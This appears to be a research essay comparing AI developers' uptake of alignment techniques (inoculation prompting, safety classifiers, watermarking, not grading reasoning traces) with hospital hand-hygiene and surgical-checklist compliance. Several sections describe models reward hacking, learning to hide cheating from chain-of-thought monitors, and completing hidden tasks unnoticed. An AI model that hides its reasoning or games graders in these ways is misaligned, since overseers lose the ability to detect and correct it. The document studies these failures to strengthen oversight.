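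Whether other frontier developers use the technique is unknown. The nearest published case comes from the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes adding examples in which the model recognizes and corrects its own cheating. Xiaomi also removed leaked solutions from its coding tasks, cut off network access, and repeatedly had an AI agent look for remaining loopholes. During the final training, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. This took much more work than adding documents, but Xiaomi had a commercial reason to do it, because a model that passes tests by copying published fixes isn't learning to repair code.

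### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier here is a separate model that screens messages to and from a chatbot and blocks dangerous material, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic described its first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

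In an automated test with 10,000 attempts to get around the safeguards, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It first runs a check that uses very little computing and draws on the chatbot's own internal activity, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This cut the extra computing to about 1% and refusals to 0.05%.

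The first version's alignment tax is not low by any ordinary standard. For a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models and screens all of its 100 million daily requests, the first version would cost $237 million a year and the second about $10 million. The first would refuse 380,000 more requests a day and the second 50,000.

Yet Anthropic switched on classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, several months before it published the cheaper design. Its safety framework promised stronger protection for any model that might seriously help a novice make such weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule this out for Opus 4. OpenAI has also described automated monitors for dangerous biology requests, starting with models it released in mid-2025. Anthropic, at least, adopted screening before it was cheap, and then had good reason to find a method that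 cost less and annoyed fewer customers.

Classifiers also suit the way these companies work, because one team can build and run them without asking the teams that train the chatbot to change anything. This makes them closer than most techniques to Shlegeris's idea of safety work by a small group. The group would still need a large computing budget for the first version and permission to block paying customers.

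### Watermarking text

Watermarking is meant to protect people who read AI-generated text but does not change a model's aims, so it is an alignment technique only in a loose sense. It is a useful case here because it worked and was cheap to run, yet the company that built it reportedly withheld it.

A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word. A simple watermark uses a secret key to mark some of them as favoured, with a different selection at each point in the text, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose those. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. Suppose they make up 50% of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text. A watermarked passage of 200 words would contain about 120 favoured words, compared with 100, plus or minus 7, in ordinary text. That difference is suspicious but not conclusive. A watermarked passage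 of 1,000 words would contain about 600, compared with 500, plus or minus 16, and a gap that large almost never happens by chance.

The Wall Street Journal reported in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (2024) that OpenAI's watermarking tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text. In OpenAI's own surveys, the general public favoured a detection tool by about four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't.

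OpenAI gave other reasons for holding back the watermark. Somebody could remove it by having another model reword the text, and the company worried about stigma for people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. These concerns are reasonable, and the first makes the tool less useful against determined cheats. But it would still have caught many students who pasted in essays unchanged. The risk of losing users seems to have been a major reason for the decision, though the public evidence doesn't show how much it mattered.

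Unlike OpenAI, Google built a watermark into its chatbot, Gemini, and released the code for other developers. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, describes a live test on about 20 million Gemini answers, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. Google was more careful with the tool for checking text, offering it first to selected testers in 2025. A watermark that teachers can't check gives students little reason to switch chatbots, so Google may have risked less than OpenAI would have.

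The European Union's AI Act has since made it compulsory for companies to mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect, as far as is technically feasible. The requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but a later amendment allowed more time for systems already on the market. The law doesn't require a statistical watermark, so companies may comply in other ways. Within Europe, though, it weakens the main commercial argument against watermarking, because rivals have to mark their text too. It is not known whether OpenAI now watermarks ChatGPT's text.

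### Which explanation fits

| Technique | Measured cost | Measured effect | Known users | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference training | Under 2% of GPT-3's training computing | People preferred a tuned model to one over 100 times larger | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Developers and their customers |
| Inoculation prompting | An added instruction per training prompt | Wider misbehaviour down 75–90% in Anthropic's test; weaker results elsewhere | Anthropic; others unknown | Users and the public |
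| Documents about well-behaved AI | About 1% of training text; 2–4 points on standard tests | Misaligned choices down from 45% to 9% | Anthropic; others unknown | Users and the public |
| Classifiers | First version 23.7% more computing and 0.38% more refusals; successor about 1% and 0.05% | Successful attacks down from 86% to 4.4% (first version) | Anthropic, OpenAI | The public |
| Text watermarking | Little computing; nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less | 99.9% accuracy with enough text | Google; OpenAI's current use unknown | Teachers, publishers and readers |

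Developers did not simply adopt whatever was cheap. Anthropic adopted classifiers before they were cheap, and OpenAI didn't use a watermark that cost almost nothing to run. The alignment tax includes money, so losing customers counts as a cost, and by that definition watermarking was never a low-tax technique for OpenAI. But then the claim that developers adopt whatever is cheap means only that they adopt what doesn't hurt them commercially, which is very close to the incentive view.

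Incentives explain watermarking best. OpenAI and Google had similar technology but made opposite choices about using it, and OpenAI had evidence that its users would object. But this compares only two companies, and they differ in many other ways. For example, Google runs a search engine and has its own reasons for wanting to recognize machine-written text.

The spread of preference training fits both the features view and the incentive view, because the benefit was easy to see and went to the developer. The organizational view better explains the use of classifiers, since Anthropic acted on a commitment it had made in advance. Incentives may still have motivated that commitment, because a company whose chatbot helped someone carry out a chemical attack would face enormous legal and political trouble.

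Inoculation and document training are the closest to what advocates usually have in mind, because they cost little, fit into existing training, and are hardly noticeable to customers. They also have the thinnest record of the five. Anthropic adopted both quickly, and its own researchers produced much of the evidence for them. That fits the organizational view, since a company will trust and understand its own results sooner than somebody else's. But Anthropic may just tell outsiders more about its training than its rivals do. If its rivals had also adopted both techniques by the end of 2025 without mentioning it, the public record would look much as it does now.

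If a developer has held off on inoculation, justified caution could also be the reason. A company has reason to wait if it has read about models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when given a certain cue, especially if it already has other ways to limit cheating. Caution is harder to justify for document training. Its main known defects are slightly lower test scores and a failure to prevent some kinds of misalignment, and a developer could check the effect on test scores using an existing model.

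### What developers could disclose

Developers could settle most of this by reporting, for each major model, whether they used a given technique, when they first used it, how much of the training or traffic it covered, and how much it reduced performance. If they tested a technique and rejected it, their reason would be especially useful. They could report all of this without publishing their training data or the wording of their prompts.

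Adoption dates would help tell the explanations apart. If three of Anthropic's rivals began using inoculation prompting within a few months of the October 2025 experiments, that would suggest that good evidence, or a respected competitor's example, is enough. If they tried it and dropped it because their models misbehaved on similar prompts, that would support caution. If they never tried it, even though a test would have taken one team a few days, incentives or inattention would be the likelier cause, since neither the tax nor the evidence would have been the obstacle.

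Figures on how much AI use each technique covers would show whether developers that adopted it apply it consistently. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists an instance of unrestricted AI agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Developers could publish such gaps as a share of all use, much as hospitals report infections per 1,000 catheter-days.

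We don't know how users respond to watermarking in practice. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark, but people who say this often carry on as before. Google could publish how Gemini's usage changed after it introduced its watermark, and again after more people could check for it. If hardly any users left, OpenAI's commercial objection would look much weaker than it did in 2023.

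## Does an agreed practice get carried out? Hand washing and the rule against grading AI reasoning

Even after an organization adopts a safety practice and its staff accept the reasons for it, they may still often skip it or get it wrong. Hand washing in hospitals is the best-studied case. AI developers have had a similar problem with a rule against rewarding or punishing a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning trace, the step-by-step thinking it writes before it answers. Following the rule takes almost no resources, but in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported breaking it by accident.

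### Hand washing since Semmelweis

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one run by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. In 1846, 11.4% of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with 2.8% in the midwives' clinic. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor there, realized that doctors and students, unlike the midwives, often came straight from dissecting corpses. In May 1847 he made everyone in the doctors' clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of washing, about 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic.

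Many senior doctors rejected his explanation, and Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861. Doctors no longer dispute that hand washing prevents infections. The WHO calls hand hygiene the most important of the standard precautions against spreading microbes, according to *Not in their hands only*, an article on responsibility for hospital hygiene.

Hospital staff still skip hand washing more often than not. Erasmus and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines in hospital care*, reviewed 96 studies from industrialized countries and found a median compliance of 40%. Doctors cleaned their hands 32% of the times they should have, and nurses 48%. Rates were lower in intensive care units (30% to 40%) than elsewhere (50% to 60%), although intensive care patients are among the most vulnerable to infection. The reviewers considered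 the studies' methods generally weak. Some studies relied on self-reports, so true compliance may have been lower.

There is little sign that compliance has improved over time. *Health Care Workers' Adherence to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Emergency Surgical Room* also puts average compliance in studies from 1981 to 2000 at 40%, with a range from 5% to 81%, and reports 41.3% in the hospital studied. The similar averages show that decades of guidelines and reminders have not made compliance routine everywhere, though they don't prove that nothing improved, because they come from different hospitals in different countries.

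One reason staff skip hand cleaning may be that it does not always protect them. In the studies that Erasmus and colleagues reviewed, staff cleaned their hands 21% of the time before touching a patient and 47% of the time afterwards. Cleaning beforehand protects the patient, while cleaning afterwards also protects the staff member. A Nigerian study had a similar pattern, with 31% compliance overall but 63% after a risk of contact with body fluids. Both results fit the incentive view, but staff may also clean more after contact because dirty hands are easier to notice then.

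### Tired staff and electronic monitoring

Cleaning one's hands takes only seconds, but a nurse who has to do it 100 times in a shift, at 20 seconds each time, would spend 33 minutes on it. This time is a much larger burden than the price of the soap, and staff have to find it when they are busiest.

In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (2015), Hengchen Dai and colleagues followed 4,157 staff in 35 hospitals through about 13.7 million occasions when they were supposed to clean their hands. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It fell more when the work was more intense, and staff complied more after a longer break between shifts.

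A nurse's employer, rules and knowledge of the evidence don't change during a shift, so they can't explain why hand washing declines over the course of one. They may help explain why compliance was low to begin with. Fatigue and competing demands are more likely causes of the decline. They also limit what further teaching can achieve, because a nurse who skips a wash late in a shift already knows that they should wash their hands.

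The evidence on teaching is discouraging. *Interventions to improve hand hygiene compliance in patient care* (2009), a Cochrane review, found little robust evidence about what works and concluded that short, one-off teaching sessions were unlikely to succeed even in the short term. BetterBirth's intensive coaching did better, but most of its gain in hand hygiene was gone by 12 months.

In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Bradley Staats and colleagues studied 71 hospital units that used radio badges to record whether each person cleaned their hands. Compliance rose sharply when individual monitoring began, and rose most in units where it was already higher. Over the next three and a half years, it peaked and then gradually declined. In units that stopped monitoring individuals, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began.

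That last result is surprising, because one would expect staff to return to their old habits, not to worse ones. Perhaps they had come to wash their hands for the monitor, and took its removal as a sign that managers no longer cared. The badges did not create a lasting habit. They could record a missed wash, but someone still had to care about the record, and staff still had to wash their hands.

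Changing the conditions of work may help more than watching individuals. *Utilizing the SEIPS model to guide hand hygiene interventions* describes an Ethiopian hospital that planned its improvements with a model covering staff, tasks, equipment and surroundings. Compliance with hand hygiene rose from 9.4% of 1,386 observed occasions to 72.1% of 639 occasions after the change. The study had no comparison group, and people may wash more often when they know they are being observed, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even after the change, staff cleaned their hands before only 54% of patient contacts and after 79% of them.

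### Why grading a trace can teach a model to hide its thinking

Reasoning traces are useful to developers because models often write down what they are about to do, including when they are about to cheat. OpenAI tested this by giving a model partly finished programs and telling it to make all the tests pass. A second model read its traces, actions and final answers. Although weaker than the first, the second model was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests, and much better than a monitor that could see only the actions and answers.

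An obvious next step would be to penalize the model whenever its trace mentions cheating. The trouble is that the model can avoid the penalty in two ways: it can stop cheating, or it can stop mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time and earns one point when it does. Cheating always earns the point, but the developer deducts 0.8 points if the trace mentions it. The average rewards are then:

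- honest work: 0.4
- cheating and saying so: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- cheating without saying so: 1.0

Penalizing reasoning traces that reveal cheating makes honest work earn more reward than open cheating. But hidden cheating earns the most, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the most reward. When OpenAI's researchers tried this penalty, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating in most cases.

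Penalizing cheating based only on the finished work can still lead a model to cheat in ways the grader misses. But it doesn't directly reward the model for leaving the cheating out of its reasoning trace, so the developer has a better chance of reading about it there. The rule usually covers rewards as well as penalties, because a grader that gives higher marks to traces that sound careful and polite also encourages the model to write for the grader.

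Researchers at several competing developers agree that readable reasoning traces are valuable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that training could easily destroy this way of monitoring models. AEI, an American think tank, summarized the paper as urging developers to keep traces clear during training, report how informative they are, and build better tools for reading them. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, refer to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to apply training pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models. Anthropic and Google state similar policies.

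A developer that follows the rule against grading reasoning traces loses a quick way to remove embarrassing text from them and has to look for cheating elsewhere. But following the rule only requires leaving the trace out of the grader's input, which takes no extra computing and doesn't make the model worse at its tasks.

### Three developers, three accidents

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards read the model's traces. The error affected about 8% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task during reinforcement learning). The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the traces also went to reward models trained on human preferences. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus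 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error in training Opus 4.6, which exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) Anthropic had also exposed traces from an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not been clear internally about whether avoiding this was a priority. That earliest case looks more like incomplete adoption than poor compliance.

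The Redwood post praised OpenAI, in contrast to Anthropic, for seemingly keeping its reasoning traces out of training. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect such exposure, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had been able to read traces during part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. So neither informed outsiders nor, apparently, OpenAI had known how well the company was following its own rule.

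Google's case was different because the penalty targeted shortcuts, the very behaviour developers want to read about in a model's reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that this penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on reasoning traces. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

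| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Reward code could read traces | Graders could read traces | A penalty for shortcuts also covered the trace |
| Extent | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview; same error in two other models | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking; other models also affected | Effect estimated from one small run that was not part of any production model |
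| Effect on traces | Unknown | No substantial effect detected | Share of shortcuts taken silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

By hospital standards, Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance on these released models was excellent. Anthropic's exposure rate was 8%, so it followed the rule in 92% of episodes, more than twice the median rate for hand washing. But when a nurse skips hand washing before treating one patient, other patients are unharmed unless an infection spreads, whereas all the training episodes shape the same model. The model can carry a habit it learned in the 8% of episodes that broke the rule into everything it does afterwards, so 92% compliance might prevent much less than 92% of the harm.

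The causes also differed. A doctor who skips hand washing usually knows the rule and could follow it at that moment, whereas there is no sign that anyone at these companies chose to expose the traces. Redwood Research, which calls its own explanation wild speculation, guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for preventing it. If so, reminding engineers of the rule would have helped little, because each of them probably thought they were following it.

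### What prevention would have cost

Redwood Research estimated that noticing the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. If an engineer costs $1 million a year, two weeks of work costs about $40,000. Redwood made its estimates from outside Anthropic, without knowing how the company's systems worked internally, and maintaining the process would cost more. Even $400,000 would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

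The simplest proposed check is to pick 100 training samples at random and look at exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of samples expose the trace, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.92^100 = 0.9998.

The person reading the samples has to know that exposed traces are a problem, which may not have been clear at Anthropic. A small sample will also usually miss very rare errors. If 0.01% of traces were exposed, 100 samples would have about a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 samples. Redwood therefore suggests checking influential parts of training, such as the end, especially closely.

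A second proposal is easier to automate. A program takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning trace, and rescores it with the reward code. If the score changes, the trace must have affected it. Graders that are themselves language models can give slightly different scores each time, so the program would also need to rescore some unchanged attempts to measure this variation. The test can run on thousands of attempts without anyone reading them.

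It would miss a grader that reads the trace but rarely reacts to it. A developer could catch that by checking which data the grader receives. The developer could also prevent it by building the training software so that traces reach the reward code only if somebody makes a deliberate exception, which is the equivalent of stocking only chlorhexidine.

Anthropic already screened its training tasks automatically for ways to cheat and for instructions that didn't match the scoring. The screening found many problems, though Anthropic had not measured how effective it was. So a company can have an elaborate check and still miss a basic error that the check wasn't designed to find. Somebody has to decide what to look for, which is one reason to make one person or team responsible for the rule.

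### How much damage did the accidents do?

Google's run is the clearest evidence that pressure on traces can do harm. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in its traces. Anyone who judged the model by its traces would have thought it was cheating less. If the 26% rise means 126 cheating solutions for every 100 at the start, the number whose traces didn't mention the cheating rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

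OpenAI argued that its own accident had done little damage. Graders with access to the traces gave very similar scores to graders without it. A measure of how much a monitor can learn from the traces stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the exposure and got about the same result, but did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The traces did not change much in the ways the researchers measured.

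The two results are compatible. In Google's run, the model lost reward for writing about shortcuts. OpenAI's graders had access to the trace, but it seems to have had little effect on their scores, and access changes what a model learns only if it affects the scores.

Redwood Research reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. The reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marked it down only in those cases, that would be 15 attempts in a million for GPT-5.4 Thinking (0.015 × 0.001; the review's figure is ten times too high). Average scores and the general measure of how informative the traces are would hardly change, but the model might learn never to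 mention the subject.

Whether so little pressure could have this effect depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. At that size, if the trace changed the score in 1% of the affected attempts, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have involved some pressure. The tests could not rule out a 1% effect, because small differences in instructions could easily make two graders that never saw the trace disagree 3% of the time.

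The reviewer put the chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress signs of dangerous goals at perhaps 3%. Even then, a model's reasoning trace would probably reveal its plan if it tried to cause harm. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals that researchers could have studied before it acted. OpenAI staff also considered the scenario unlikely but said they could not share their reasons. The analysis can reassure a reader who trusts OpenAI, but the reviewer said it would not convince someone who assumed the company had chosen its evidence selectively.

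Anthropic made a weaker claim about its own models. It did not know how much the exposure had affected Mythos Preview, but considered it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at keeping secrets. In a test where models try to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long traces, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, so this result doesn't show that the exposure was responsible. In a separate test, paraphrasing its reasoning about mathematics problems did not make its answers worse, which suggests that the wording didn't contain a hidden code.

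Accidental grading may not be the main threat to readable traces. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mostly for reasons other than accidental grading. Models sometimes do part of their thinking in the final answer, which developers do grade, and the habits they learn there can carry over to the trace. Developers also train new models on transcripts from old ones. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so the effects of an old mistake could persist in later models.

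Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, found another possible cause of reasoning traces that don't match a model's behaviour. They trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes, and the models learned to exploit the loopholes despite being told not to. The traces matched what the model did in a run without a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, but not in a run with that penalty, which is commonly used to keep training stable. This comparison covers only two runs, but nobody was grading the traces in either.

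*Not in their hands only* notes that until recently, infection-control experts thought staff's hands were the main route by which microbes passed between patients, which encouraged the belief that cleaner hands alone could greatly reduce infections. If other routes matter too, a hospital could have perfect hand hygiene and still have many infections. Similarly, a developer could keep every reasoning trace away from its graders and still have a model whose traces are uninformative. For this reason, Redwood warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the rule against grading reasoning.

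Better measurement could narrow the disagreement. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. If researchers could apply it to rare statements in traces, they might be able to estimate how much exposure is dangerous instead of relying on plausible guesses.

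### Do automatic checks succeed where reminders fail?

Automatic checks will probably work better for the trace rule than for hand washing, because a program can stop a faulty task from entering training, while a hospital badge can only report that a nurse has missed a wash. The program is also as reliable at the end of a long day as at the start, and it works even if the people it checks dislike it, as long as they can't easily switch it off.

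OpenAI's scan has shown that automation can find old mistakes, but it is not yet known whether it can prevent new ones. People can also undermine a check that works. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 new training tasks, ten of which expose the trace. A check that catches all ten but wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise about 30 alarms, 20 of them false. Teams with a deadline might start overriding it, and managers might let them. The developer might also stop maintaining the check, as some hospital units stopped individual monitoring.

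A developer could test the check by having engineers who don't run it plant tasks that expose reasoning traces, then remove any the check missed before training starts. If the check caught 100 out of 100 planted tasks, it would probably miss fewer than 3% of faults of that kind. Anthropic has done something similar with its system for detecting cheating during training, which caught about 90% of the known tricks that researchers tried. It missed one trick because an inoculation prompt had described that trick as allowed.

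To compare checks with reminders, a developer could randomly divide new training tasks into two groups. Engineers building the first group would get clear written instructions and a reminder before each launch. Tasks in the second group would also have to pass the automatic check. An independent audit would then count the tasks with exposed traces in each group before any training began, so the experiment would put no model at risk. With 200 tasks in each group and an error rate of 5% under reminders, the audit should find about ten faulty tasks in the first group. If the check had no effect, ten faulty tasks would all fall in the reminder group only about one time in 1,000.

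Such a trial would show whether the check keeps traces out of grading, but not whether the traces remain informative. To find that out, developers need to test each model's traces. OpenAI has published many of its tests for this so that other companies can use them, and has added results for some older models to its own reports. These tests need to be ready early. Cheng points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its traces, because the test for this did not yet exist.

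Developers could also report how many faulty tasks their checks caught and how many reached training anyway. A report that none reached training would mean little without the number caught. The engineers might have stopped making the mistake, or the check might have stopped working after somebody rewrote the training software. Developers could test whether the check still works by planting a few faults in every new version of the software.

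## Do mandates and public reporting produce real use?

A government can require a safety practice and publish how often each organization complies. Ontario did both with the surgical checklist. Its hospitals soon reported almost perfect compliance, but deaths after surgery hardly changed.

### The checklist and the 2009 study

WHO launched its 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. The operating team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any risks such as allergies. At the "time-out", just before the first cut, they give their names and roles, confirm the procedure and raise any concerns. Before the patient leaves the room, they count the instruments and discuss the recovery.

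A study published in 2009 compared patients at eight hospitals around the world before and after the hospitals introduced the surgical checklist. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of the study's publication.

There were reasons to expect less. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that earlier research suggested even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. North American hospitals had also been doing much of what was on the list for years, such as marking the surgical site and monitoring the patient's oxygen. And the study had no control group, so its results may include a background trend.

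### Ontario's reporting rule

Ontario's health ministry made the checklist compulsory in September 2009 and began public reporting of compliance in July 2010 (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016, *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*). Each hospital reported the share of its operations in which the team had used the checklist. A coordinator, often the nurse in the room, decided whether an operation counted as compliant. Reported compliance province-wide was 92% in the spring of 2010 and never fell below 98% after that June.

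Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist and the other starting three months after. The two periods covered 109,341 and 106,370 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery was 0.71% before the checklist and 0.65% afterwards. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no hospital had a significant change in deaths.

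The checklist may still have prevented some deaths. The margin of error ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the halving in the 2009 study but not a smaller benefit. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the second period.

### Why deaths barely fell

One explanation is paper compliance, meaning that staff recorded the checklist as done when they had skipped or rushed it. Another is that the researchers looked too soon. The checklist may also have been less effective than the 2009 study suggested.

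Staff accounts support the first explanation. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews conducted in 2011 with 51 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another said there was no record of whether the team had covered each item or who had been in the room.

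Many staff had learned about the checklist from an email or memo and felt that managers had imposed it on them, much as English staff felt about Matching Michigan. Nurses often had to lead the checks in front of surgeons who resisted them. Some doctors also doubted the evidence for the checklist.

The interviews can't show how common any of this was. Only 22 of the 607 invited doctors took part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Doctors also gave much the same accounts in every province, so Ontario's reporting rule may not have been the main cause.

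Recordings and direct observation give a better idea of the gap between reported and actual use. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes an American hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance, but audio recordings showed that teams carried out the checklist accurately in 73.6% of operations. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) likewise contrasts high compliance in British hospital audits with poorer performance under direct observation.

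*Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* covers the largest set of recordings, from 7,243 operations. Teams held a time-out in 98.4% of them, so a public report of time-outs would show nearly full compliance. But on average only about three-quarters of the staff stopped what they were doing and took part. Teams that introduced themselves completed 31.3% of the checklist prompts and the other teams completed 18.7%, which works out to roughly a quarter overall.

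Poor use could explain the whole Ontario result. The 2009 study found a 47% fall in deaths. If proper use has that effect, Ontario's 8.5% fall would mean that teams used the checklist properly in about 18% of operations (0.085 ÷ 0.47). But if they used it properly every time, 8.5% would be the checklist's full effect. Ontario's figures fit both cases equally well, because the only measure of use was the hospitals' own reports.

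The short study period is a weaker explanation. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who helped to develop and test the checklist, raised it in a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* They also objected that the Ontario study included day surgery, such as eye operations, in which hardly anyone dies. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer comparison periods, and they found no significant improvement among inpatients alone. O'Leary and colleagues compared full years for children's surgery in Ontario and found complications in 4.08% of cases before the checklist and 4.12% after. Only one child in either group died, so their study can't show whether the checklist affects deaths. Other studies had reported large benefits after shorter periods than theirs.

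The early estimate was probably too high. In the same debate, David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that the striking results came mostly from before-and-after studies or from selected patients. In one Dutch hospital, for example, deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so patients whose teams completed it would have done better even if it had no effect.

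In the one randomized trial they cite, conducted in two Norwegian hospitals, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The analysis also excluded patients in the checklist group whose teams had not used the checklist, which could have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

Compliance that existed only on paper and an inflated early estimate probably both contributed. Ontario's published figures couldn't show how much each mattered, a serious failing in a system meant to tell the public whether hospitals were using the checklist.

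### Supported programmes in South Carolina and Scotland

Results looked better in two places that gave hospitals much more help:

| | Ontario | South Carolina | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Support | No formal team training required | Twelve-step programme with coaching | Local leaders, training and national meetings |
| Patients | All surgery, including day cases | Inpatients | Inpatients |
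| Deaths before | 0.71% | 3.38% | 0.76% (2000) |
| Deaths after | 0.65% | 2.84% | 0.46% (2014) |
| Comparison | None | Other hospitals: 3.50% to 3.71% | Earlier trend continued: 0.72% in 2014 |

In South Carolina, hospitals adapted the checklist to their own needs and tried it on a small scale. They then watched teams use it and coached them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. The figures in the table are for the 14 hospitals that had finished the programme by the end of 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports a 22% difference between their mortality trend and that of 44 other hospitals. The two groups had similar trends before the programme began.

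Because the hospitals selected themselves, their results are hard to interpret. *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 64 of the 65 hospitals that performed surgery in the state joined at least one activity, but only 23 finished the active part. Hospitals with capable managers and cooperative surgeons were probably more likely to finish, and they might have improved anyway. Urbach and Dimick note that deaths across the state did not fall significantly.

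Singer and colleagues report that, even with this support, teams performed at least 80% of the items in only about half of the operations observed. The hospitals chose the observers, so the true figure could be lower. The reported figure is much lower than Ontario's 98%, but it is more informative because observers watched the operations and scored each item separately.

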